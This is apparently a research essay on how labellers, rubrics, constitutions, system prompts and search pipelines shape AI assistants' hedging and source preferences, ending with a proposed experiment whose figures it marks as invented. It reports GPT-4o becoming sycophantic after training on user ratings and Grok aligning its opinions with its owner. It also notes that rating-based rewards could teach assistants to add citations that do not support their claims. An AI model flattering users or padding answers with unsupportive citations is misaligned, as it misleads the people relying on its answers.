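| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured the plain answer in the paired test, as every other judge did, and its accuracy fell further than GPT-4o's. But when it graded single answers, it accepted slightly more of the hedged ones. A judge that seems fair to hedged answers when it grades them one at a time may still be biased when it labels pairs.

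The hedges also made the judges reject more wrong answers. Llama 3 8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. But it also rejected more than half of the hedged right answers, so it was treating the hedge as a sign of error rather than getting better at spotting mistakes.

Hedging barely affected people who graded answers to 100 of the same questions. Three people graded each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of one judgement in 300. On the full set of right and wrong answers, hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points. The human result is compatible with evidence that annotators choose hedged answers less often in preference data, because the tasks differ. The people in this test only had to check whether a response matched a reference answer, while preference labellers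 often have no reference answer and say which response they like better. An AI labeller marked down hedged answers even with the reference answer.

Some of the hedges in the test were strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a strict grader might reasonably say commits to nothing. The results therefore don't show how the judges would treat a mild hedge like "probably".

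Even so, the effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons against the weaker one, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its outputs.

Newer AI judges still mark down hedging. This was true of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 and of the AI reviewers of rewritten conference papers, among which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 penalized it most strongly.

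Claude's result is a problem for the idea that a constitution protects against this bias, because Claude helps produce its own training data. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions. If Claude's preference for confident wording affects these rankings, it could pass from one version to the next. The preference may not carry over, because a model that ranks answers against the constitution has explicit instructions about confidence that a reviewer of conference papers lacks. In EMBER, however, changing the judges' prompts reduced the bias without removing it.

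Human taste also influenced the AI labellers in 2022. For the version with step-by-step reasoning, Bai and colleagues used the helpful RLHF model as the labeller, and human feedback had already shaped that model's preferences.

The effect of an AI labeller also depends on the question it is asked. EMBER's judges had to decide which response was correct, but a labeller deciding which of two pieces of medical advice is less harmful might prefer the one with more caveats. The AlpacaFarm comparison of human and GPT-4 labels came closer to changing only the labeller, but it measured truthfulness and didn't measure hedging or compare written principles.

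### What Anthropic now asks for

The sixteen principles from 2022 are a poor guide to what Anthropic trains for today. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long document that mostly explains the company's reasons, and it has a section on honesty. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of it, want Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also want Claude to admit when it doesn't know something, to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to.

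This could affect which sources a model prefers. Schuster and colleagues found that 13 open models tended to rank government sources first, but none of them was a Claude model. If Anthropic's training works as intended, Claude should give less weight to an official claim when there is good evidence against it, but it need not distrust officials in general. When two invented tables conflict and the source is the only evidence, a well-calibrated model could still side with the table attributed to the civil registry.

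The same document contains several instructions against hedging. Askell and Carlsmith say that unnecessary caveats, disclaimers and warnings make Claude annoying and less useful, as do "wishy-washy" answers given out of needless caution. They also say that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone is a breach of honesty.

A count of hedges can't show whether Claude follows its constitution, because it doesn't show which answers were correct. Suppose a model hedges 30% of its answers before training and 20% afterwards. The training did what the constitution asks if the model dropped hedges from answers that were nearly always right, but did the opposite if it dropped them from unreliable ones.

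Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement about search results. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool, for example, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The constitution doesn't rank newspapers or explain how to recognise an unreliable site. That detail may be in separate guidelines. Askell and Carlsmith say these might cover how to weigh search results of differing reliability, and that Anthropic may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely. An outsider who finds that Claude prefers one newspaper to another therefore can't tell whether the preference came from the constitution, an unpublished guideline or the pretraining text.

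Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A test of one of those specialised models would provide little evidence about the constitution's effect.

### OpenAI also trains towards a written text

OpenAI, usually treated as the RLHF company in this comparison, also has a long written description of how its models should behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI states that it trains its models to align with the document's principles. That version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, alongside avoiding factual errors and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

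OpenAI has since revised the text at least twice. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The current version, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

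The two companies want much the same thing on stated uncertainty, and they also treat instructions found in web pages similarly. Anthropic wants Claude to treat these instructions as information rather than as commands, and OpenAI's 2025 text gives them no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Neither rule covers whether a model accepts a page's factual claims, so a model could ignore every command on a website and still repeat its false statistics.

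The documents differ more in form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's text as principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened this contrast, though he finds the new version similar to the old one overall. Anthropic argues that explaining its reasons helps a model apply them in unfamiliar situations. If that is right, the two documents could have different effects even where they prescribe the same behaviour, but comparing finished products can't test this.

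Style is another difference. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in October, and KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on user preferences. This affects accessible wording most directly, since one user may want technical terms and another plain language. Hedging is harder to classify. Asking for short, blunt answers is a style preference, but removing "probably" from a doubtful claim also makes the answer less honest.

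OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a benchmark for how well models follow such documents, starts by pointing to significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do.

Compliance with a written specification can vary considerably among one company's models. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that among earlier models, the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking complied with the Model Spec clearly more often than GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant, which don't reason at length before answering. Later GPT-5 models all scored in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI graded all these models against the same text, so the text alone can't explain the differences. Part of the improvement over time may also reflect changes to the document, because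 the older models were trained before the version used to grade them existed.

The methods may be converging too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report, says that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the Model Spec's principles, and compares the approach to Anthropic's. Both companies train towards a written text, so comparing "the RLHF company" with "the constitution company" doesn't compare two distinct training methods. Their products also differ in labels, algorithms and base models, in ways the texts don't describe.

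### Why rates of declining to answer can't settle it

People often compare assistants by how often they decline to answer or admit doubt. In the search test by Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 admitted doubt in its wrong answers more often than GPT-5 did, but adding one clause to the system prompts closed the gap. The original difference may therefore not be evidence in favour of the constitution.

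Both companies ask in writing for honesty about uncertainty, yet in the original figures, without the clause, both models mentioned no uncertainty in the great majority of their wrong answers.

Rates of declining have a further problem, which would remain even if two companies used identical prompts and questions. A model that declines more often may simply know less. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when

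p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 75% when k = 3. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. A developer can set this penalty in training with or without a constitution.

In a hypothetical example, two models have the same 50% threshold and receive the same 100 questions. On every question, each model has either a 90% or a 20% chance of being right, and its confidence matches that chance.

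| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a 90% chance of being right | 60 | 80 |
| Questions with a 20% chance of being right | 40 | 20 |
| Declined | 40 | 20 |
| Answered correctly, on average | 54 | 72 |
| Answered wrongly, on average | 6 | 8 |

Model A declines twice as often as Model B, although both follow the same rule and are equally well calibrated. Among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Model A declined 87% and Model B declined 71%, so Model A still looks more careful after this attempt to correct for knowledge. To find out whether the models differ in caution, a researcher would have to compare their behavior on questions where they have the same chance of being right.

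Refusals on grounds of harm also make the figures harder to interpret. An assistant that refuses a question about drug doses may be able to answer it correctly, but a benchmark that treats every refusal as an admission of ignorance would count that refusal as humility. The 2022 RLHF model would have scored well on such a benchmark because of the refusals that Bai and colleagues wanted to remove.

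## What system prompts, search tools and page design change

Two companies could use identical weights and still sell assistants that appear to trust different sources, because a model in a search product works only with what the product gives it. Suppose somebody asks an assistant how long a passport must stay valid for a trip abroad. The model receives the company's system prompt and then the question, and writes one or more search queries. A search engine ranks matching pages from its index. The product extracts text from some of them, the model writes an answer from that text, and the product shows some of the pages as citations.

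A model may cite a travel blog instead of a government site because it prefers blogs. It may also do so because the query suited the blog better, the index lacked the government page, or the extracted text left out the relevant rule.

### The system prompt

Users rarely see the system messages that instruct a model. OpenAI says in its 2025 Model Spec that it may insert such messages into a conversation, and that outside developers may not know that they exist or what they contain. A researcher who tests a model through OpenAI's API, the interface for other people's programs, therefore can't be sure that the model has no hidden instructions.

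In July 2025, xAI added instructions to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, for controversial questions that required a search. It told the model to look for sources representing all sides and told it, "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased." The programmer Simon Willison posted a copy of the prompt on GitHub (simonw, 2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI had warned Grok in an earlier prompt not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

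The instruction applies only to opinions. A model that followed it exactly would still accept a newspaper's report of when a law passed, but would discount the same newspaper's editorial about the law. Someone who noticed this without knowing about the prompt might attribute it to the pretraining text or the labellers.

The New York Times tested how far xAI's system prompts changed Grok's answers by putting 41 political questions to it through the API under the successive prompts xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May, Grok wouldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With a July prompt that encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, it replied that data and analysis suggested more violent incidents on the left.

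By 11 July, xAI's updates to Grok's instructions had moved more than half of its answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok that runs without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

If the same Grok model answered throughout, only the prompts can explain these shifts. But xAI changed several prompt lines at once, so the test can't isolate the effect of the line about the media. The test also measured the political slant of the answers, not which outlets Grok treated as trustworthy.

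xAI ran a narrower test of its own after Grok's account on X posted offensive replies on 8 July. By trying variations of the prompt, the company traced the problem to three lines, about being blunt, matching the tone of a post and replying like a human. The line about media bias was not one of them. Willison points out that one of the three had never appeared in the system prompts xAI published, so the published versions are not a complete record of what Grok received.

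### Whether to search, and for what

An assistant that doesn't search has no search results to cite, even if it would have trusted the pages it found. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in only 50.3% of 380 requests made through the API, although the researchers had made the search tool available. The figure for Google's gemini-3.5-flash was 88.2%. When gpt-5.4-mini didn't search, its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters. A reader could wrongly conclude from the missing citations that the model gives sources little weight, or from the lack of conflicting evidence that it is confident in its answer.

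When an assistant searches, it rarely uses the user's own words. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the queries behind ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, asking each question 20 times. In the two versions they tested on the full set, none of the observable queries exactly matched the question. For Chinese questions, 67.0% of runs with GPT-5.3 Instant and 69.6% with GPT-5.5 Instant used only English queries. Searching in English could make the assistant appear to distrust Chinese websites even if the model would believe them as readily as English ones.

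The model's habits and the product's instructions both affect what the model searches for. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. xAI, quoted by Willison, said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then tried to align itself with the company. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

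xAI responded by changing the prompts. It told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on Musk's stated beliefs. For questions about Grok's identity, it added that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". After that change, a test of whether Grok believed web pages about itself would have measured this rule along with anything Grok had learned in training.

### What the search returns

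Search results limit what a model can cite. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tested gpt-5.4-nano by asking it 651 questions repeatedly through OpenAI's API. All 22,315 pages the model cited came from its search results. A site that never appears in the results will therefore look distrusted, even if the model would have trusted it.

Versions of ChatGPT differed much more in how many pages they retrieved than in how many they cited. The table shows Jiang and colleagues' averages per answer.

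| ChatGPT version | Search queries | Main pages retrieved | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 39.38 | 5.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 18.74 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 73.51 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 23.47 | 6.53 |

The model and the search system may both have changed between versions, so this comparison doesn't hold the weights fixed. The versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also answered fewer questions because OpenAI withdrew them before the researchers had finished.

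The same version often retrieved different pages when a question was repeated. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages retrieved for a typical question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14. Pages that appeared in more runs were also more likely to be cited when retrieved. An apparent preference in one run could therefore be contradicted by the next.

### Reddit's falling share

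Several companies track each website's share of an assistant's citations. Promptwatch found that Reddit received an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026, but only 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported the fall without linking it to a new model. A natural interpretation is that ChatGPT had come to trust Reddit less.

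The timing suggests a more complicated explanation. On 8 August, the proportion of ChatGPT's queries restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*. The same day, queries per answer rose from about 1.08 to 1.83, and Reddit's share fell from nearly 4% to around 2.5%. The second, steeper fall came six days later.

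The extra searches could explain the first drop without any change in what the model trusts. If they returned as many pages per query as before, none of them from Reddit, and the model kept choosing from the larger pool at the same rates, Reddit's share would fall to 3.83% × 1.08 / 1.83, or about 2.3%. This can't explain the second drop, since a share of 0.52% would require a pool about seven times as large as the original.

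Promptwatch doesn't know what happened on 14 August and hasn't ruled out a fault in its own data collection. Over the same period, Reddit's citations also fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode, so the cause may not lie entirely with OpenAI. ChatGPT also didn't stop using Reddit altogether. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, describes an answer in which one Reddit forum received six of the eight citations.

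ChatGPT's citations of Reddit had changed abruptly before. They rose 87% from 23 July 2025, according to figures from another tracking company, Profound, in MarTech's *ChatGPT traffic to websites is down 52% in a month*. They collapsed that September, around the same time that Google removed a setting that let outside companies retrieve 100 search results at once. The analyst Kevin Indig suggested that OpenAI's data suppliers could no longer easily reach the lower results, where Reddit threads often appear. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) questions whether this was the cause. If Indig is right, the drop resulted from Google's decision and doesn't show that ChatGPT had come to trust Reddit less.

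A shift towards official sources is just as hard to interpret. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, October 2026) reported that government health sites, research sites and regulators had climbed ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites had fallen. This resembles the preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues found in open models. But citation counts can't show whether the model trusts regulators more or the search system returns their pages more often, and a company can update either without announcing it.

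### One provider, two sets of sources

*Sources of Truth* compared three providers' products with their APIs, which shows how much the surrounding system could matter. It counted the different websites each cited in answers to English questions.

| Product | Model used through the API | Websites, product | Websites, API | Share of ten most-cited, product | Share of ten most-cited, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
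| ChatGPT | gpt-5.4-mini | 641 | 21 | 52.0% | 97.4% |
| Google AI Overview | gemini-3.5-flash | 468 | 457 | 43.4% | 41.2% |
| Perplexity | Sonar | 221 | 174 | 50.2% | 46.1% |

OpenAI's model appears to rely on a handful of sites through the API, while ChatGPT draws on more websites than either of the other products. Skipping half of the searches probably doesn't explain a thirtyfold difference. However, the product and the API may not run the same model, so different weights could be part of the reason. The other two rows match closely in how many sites each system cited and how concentrated the citations were, but the sites themselves could still differ.

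*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares a chat interface with an API on the same prompts. On a test of social bias, the two cited mostly different pages. The chat interface cited 72% of the pages that either cited, and the API cited 31%. These figures total 103%, so only about 3% of the pages appeared in both. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work by Grossman and colleagues that found little overlap even among Google's Search, AI Overviews and Gemini.

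Jiang and colleagues tried to reconstruct ChatGPT's sources by combining five pages of Google results with 20 API runs for each question, using models comparable to the ones in ChatGPT. The combined results contained only 28.3% of the pages that GPT-5.3 Instant cited in ChatGPT and 26.2% of those that GPT-5.5 Instant cited, though they covered about half of the cited websites. An API test can still show how a model treats a given set of documents, but it is a poor guide to which documents ChatGPT's users get.

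### The text of the page

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, kept the model and the search results fixed. They had GPT-5.4 search the web to answer everyday questions and saved each conversation. For 113 questions, they picked two pages from the same search that supported the same fact. They had one of the pages rewritten in two ways, as continuous prose and as structured text with headings and lists. Both versions kept the page's facts and caveats. They then reran only the last step, in which the model writes its answer.

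One question was about the rule that a passport must be valid for six months. Both pages came from the same publisher and stated the rule in nearly the same words. The rewritten page received no citations as prose, whichever page came first. It received three citations as structured text when the pages were in one order and four when they were in the other. The unchanged competing page was cited every time.

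Across all the questions, structure added an average of 0.50 citations per answer to the rewritten page (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The competing page lost almost no citations, and the total number of citations didn't rise. The chance of a page being cited at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so it is unclear whether structure helped. The two versions also differed in some of their wording, so formatting may not explain the whole effect.

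The model's weights determine how it responds to headings and lists, but which publisher benefits depends on how the page is designed and how the product extracts its text. If an extraction tool removed the headings from one site and kept them on another, the model could appear to trust the second site more. Small changes in how a page describes its publisher might matter too. Khan and colleagues found that models often judged a news outlet's prestige differently when its age was given as a number of years rather than as a founding date.

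A page's position in the search results matters less than raw citation counts suggest. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a search and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth. But when Selvam and Ghosh swapped the order of two matched pages, the higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and it had no effect in a separate check. Search engines put more relevant pages first, so most of the original gap probably comes from differences between the pages themselves. Citations also vary by chance. When the researchers reran a subset of identical conversations, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

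The length of the extract may also affect whether a page is cited. In ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 Instant version, 16.9% of the extracts from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of those from uncited pages. Jiang and colleagues only observed this difference, and long extracts may simply come from better pages.

### Which citations the user sees

The last step is the display, which can change how many sources a product appears to use. The chat interface in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* showed citations in the text and further sources in a "More Results" panel, while the API returned only the sources in the answer. Counting the panel would make the product look more thorough than the API, even if both had written the same answer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, warns that companies reveal different parts of the search process,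 so a final list of citations isn't a complete record of the search results.

Providers also differ in how many sources they cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports averages of 14.7 per answer for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini. These counts could affect how trustworthy an assistant seems, because users tend to prefer answers with more citations.

The evidence for this comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. They ran a public website where people put questions to two anonymous search assistants and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for features of the answers. For citations, it amounts to

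log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + β × (scaled difference in number of citations)

The estimate of β was 0.209, so an assistant that leads an equally strong one by one unit on this scale should win about 55% of the votes. Longer answers also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.334.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users apparently gave credit for citations without checking the pages.

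The results are correlational, so answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. The researchers also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on general chat questions, with in-text citations turned off. The search version won 143 votes and lost 156, with 245 ties. Users still preferred it for factual questions, so search can improve an answer even when users don't see the citations.

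### How ratings return to the weights

Votes like these can become preference data. Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on them to evaluate new assistants, possibly together with objective measures. If a developer trained an assistant with such a reward model but without objective measures, an irrelevant citation could raise the reward almost as much as a supporting one. The assistant might then learn to add citations that don't support its claims.

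Models could pick up preferences among sources in the same way. In the Search Arena votes, citing Wikipedia counted slightly against an answer (−0.071), while citing technology sites, community blogs and social media counted slightly in its favour (0.073, 0.061 and 0.057). The researchers suspect that users often rejected Wikipedia because its articles were too broad or too old for the question. A reward model trained on these votes might learn to penalise Wikipedia citations whatever the question.

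OpenAI has described a case in which feedback from a product's users did change a model's behaviour. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small number of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

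OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly, then restored the previous version of the model. The update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought the changes might have caused the problem in combination, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. The episode concerned flattery and agreement, not citations, but it shows that product design can affect training, because clicks on a rating button can supply part of the reward used to train the next model.

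### What prompts leave in place

Product design can't explain all of a model's preferences. In Khan and colleagues' tests, which used no search engine, models favoured certain outlets even after being told not to. In the New York Times test, about a third of Grok's answers moved left while xAI was trying to make it less "woke", which suggests that a prompt doesn't give a company precise control over a model's answers.

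A product can also hide a preference its model has. If a search returns only government pages about passports, a model that favors government sources and one that favors travel blogs will cite the same sites. The difference will appear only when the model receives both a blog and a government page that contradict each other.

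## An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the causes by training many assistants from the same open models and changing one factor at a time. The study described here is a proposal, and its settings and figures are invented except where a source is named.

Every assistant starts as a base model, learns to answer questions from one shared set of example answers, and then goes through preference training. Five things vary:

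| Factor | Settings | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Olmo 3 7B or Llama 3.1 8B | Example answers, preference pairs, labels |
| Labeller | People or a language model | Pairs, instructions, layout of the labelling page |
| Rubric | None, general, or explicit about sources and hedging | Pairs, pool of labellers |
| Algorithm | DPO or PPO | Pairs, labels, starting model |
| Random seed | At least three | Everything else |

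The first four factors give 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, so training each with three seeds produces 72 assistants. PPO also requires a separate reward model for each combination of base model, label set and seed, which adds 36 reward models.

Four of the combinations resemble two familiar recipes, each applied to both base models. Training with PPO on human labels made without a rubric is close to basic RLHF. Training with PPO on AI labels made with an explicit rubric is close to the second stage of constitution-based training. The other 20 combinations are meant to show which differences between the two recipes matter.

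Murthy and colleagues came closest to this design, but their two datasets had different prompts and answers as well as different labellers. In the proposed study, every labeller compares the same answers to the same prompts, so labellers can influence the assistant only through their labels. If people and the AI chose the same answer in every pair, training on either set of labels would produce the same assistant, whatever the algorithm. It therefore makes sense to collect all the labels first and train only if they differ.

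### The same instructions for people and the AI

The most important step is to give the human and AI labellers the same written principles, word for word, because the usual comparison changes both the labeller and the rubric.

With no rubric, the labeller sees only the question "Which answer is better?" The general rubric's criteria are correctness, usefulness and clarity, with no mention of sources or certainty. The explicit rubric is about as long, but adds instructions, for example to prefer the answer whose stated certainty fits the documents, to prefer the answer that mentions any conflict between them, and to give more weight to a source with direct knowledge of the facts. Including the general rubric shows whether labellers respond to the content of the explicit one or just become more careful when given any rubric.

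Neither rubric mentions technical vocabulary, so if the explicit rubric changed the labellers' preference for plain wording, that would be a side effect a developer would want to know about.

Each worker should see only one rubric, chosen at random, because people can't forget instructions they have already read. The AI labeller should come from a different family than either base model, since reward models tend to favour text from their own family. A second AI labeller would also help, because a study with only one would measure that model's preferences rather than the effect of AI labelling in general.

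People and AI may choose differently even with a shared rubric. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied the latitude that principles leave to whoever applies them. In their opening example, a tired user asks for health advice. An answer can be accurate, refer the user to a doctor or reduce the user's anxiety, and the best answer depends on which principle the labeller puts first. In two existing datasets of human choices, they found that labellers often used this latitude arbitrarily. The choices of three commercial models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also differed significantly from the human preferences. The explicit rubric should therefore state which principle takes priority when two conflict, and the pairs should include such conflicts.

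*RLTHF* (2025) comes closer to changing only the labeller. It compares models trained with DPO on AI labels, human labels and a mixture of the two, and scores them by how often they win comparisons. When its method chose which answers people labelled, a model trained using 6–7% of the human labels won more often than one trained on all of them. The paper attributes this partly to removing noisy examples from the training data, which is a good reason to keep every pair in every condition of the proposed study. If researchers dropped pairs from the human-labelled set because people disagreed on them, but kept those pairs in the AI-labelled set, they would change the data as well as the labeller.

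Human labels would probably be the largest expense. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than one cent. Labeling 10,000 pairs under each of three rubrics would cost roughly $30,000 to $300,000 with human labels and less than $300 with AI labels.

### Pairs that differ in the right way

The answers have to differ in the traits under study, or the assistant can't learn anything about those traits from the labels. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Value Drifts*, where they tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. Preference training on two popular datasets barely changed the stances, whichever algorithm they used. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets differed mostly in style and length, and took much the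 same positions.

They then had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO shifted the probability that Llama 3 3B supported immigration by 0.53. SimPO, a related algorithm, shifted it by 0.15, and PPO did not shift it. So the algorithm mattered, but only once the answers in each pair took clearly different stances. For the same reason, a study of hedging that used ordinary preference data could easily find no effect of labeller, rubric or algorithm.

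The 10,000 pairs could consist of four groups:

- 2,000 source pairs, in which the prompt contains two conflicting documents and each answer follows one of them. Every conflict appears twice, with the sources' names swapped the second time.
- 2,000 hedge pairs, in which the answers make the same claim with and without a hedge. The documents support half of the claims well and the other half poorly.
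- 2,000 readability pairs, made like the counterfactual pairs for jargon, with the same facts in plain and technical wording.
- 4,000 ordinary pairs, so that the assistants also learn to be useful.

The hedge pairs need both kinds of claim because a good labeller should prefer the hedge only when the evidence is weak.

### A worked example

Suppose labellers prefer the hedged answer in the following shares of the hedge pairs. The example omits the general rubric for brevity.

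| | No rubric | Explicit rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 30% | 45% |
| AI labellers | 28% | 50% |

The usual comparison sets human labellers without a rubric against AI labellers with one. It finds a difference of 50 − 30 = 20 points and attributes it to the method. With all four figures, researchers can divide it up:

effect of the rubric = ((45 − 30) + (50 − 28)) / 2 = (15 + 22) / 2 = 18.5 points

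effect of the labeller = ((28 − 30) + (50 − 45)) / 2 = (−2 + 5) / 2 = 1.5 points

interaction = (50 − 28) − (45 − 30) = 22 − 15 = 7 points

The first two effects add up to the 20 points, nearly all of them from the rubric. A company that kept its human labellers and gave them the rubric would get 15 of the 20 points. If it instead replaced the labellers with an AI and wrote no rubric, hedged answers would win slightly less often than before.

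The interaction means that the rubric changes the AI's choices by 7 points more than it changes people's. The labeller's effect therefore depends on which change is made first. If the rubric is added first, it contributes 15 points and the switch to AI labellers contributes 5. If the switch comes first, it contributes −2 points and the rubric contributes 22. The total is 20 either way, and the calculation averages the two orders to weight them equally.

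If each of the four conditions has 2,000 labels and all the labels are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2.1 points for each average effect and 4.2 for the interaction. The rubric's effect would be clear, but the labeller's effect could be zero, and the interaction could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 points. A study large enough to detect the average effects can therefore be too small to estimate the interaction precisely.

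Careless labelling could also create part of the interaction. Suppose that people really prefer the hedged answer in 25% of pairs without the rubric and in 43.75% with it, but that 10% of their labels are reversed by mistake. The recorded figures would be 30% and 45%, as in the table:

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30%

0.9 × 43.75% + 0.1 × 56.25% = 45%

The rubric's real effect on people would then be 18.75 points instead of 15. If the AI made no such mistakes, the interaction would shrink from 7 points to 3.25. Researchers could estimate the error rate by showing each worker some pairs twice. They could also reverse enough of the AI's labels at random to make them as noisy as the human ones, then train a few extra assistants on them.

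The 50% figure is also ambiguous. An AI that preferred the hedge for 90% of the poorly supported claims and 10% of the well-supported ones would be following the rubric closely, but one that chose at random would also score about 50%. The study should report results for the two kinds of claim separately.

### Measuring the assistants

Tests of the finished assistants show what they learned, which may differ from what the labels gave them a chance to learn. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human choices could closely reproduce people's priorities among principles, but that RLHF did not necessarily pass those priorities on to the language model.

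Researchers would make three changes, each with the content fixed, and test every assistant as a reader, a writer and a judge:

| What changes | As a reader | As a writer | As a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named source | Which of two conflicting claims the assistant adopts | Which claim it states flatly and which it attributes to somebody | How much its score for an answer changes with the name of the cited source |
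| The hedge | Whether it adopts a claim less often when the document hedges | How often it hedges claims with strong and weak support | How much its score changes when an answer gains a hedge |
| The readability | Whether it follows the plain or the technical version of a passage | How technical its wording is when it explains a fixed list of facts | How much its score changes between plain and technical versions |

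For the top left cell, researchers could use the source-preference measure from Schuster and colleagues, who have released their data and code. The tests should use sources and topics that were not in the preference pairs. Otherwise an assistant could score well by memorizing which invented newspaper usually won in those pairs.

The experiment should test each assistant with and without the chat template, with and without a system prompt telling it to acknowledge doubt openly, and with and without search. These eight conditions require no further training. When there is no template, the text of the system prompt can go at the start of the input. The experiment should also run the same tests on the two base models, including a version with a plain "User" and "Assistant" transcript. This would help fill a gap, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, among others, tested the template only on tuned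 models.

The effect of the system prompt also helps readers judge the size of the other effects. If adding one sentence to the prompt raised hedging by 40 points and the choice of labeller raised it by 2, a developer who wanted more hedging would start with the prompt.

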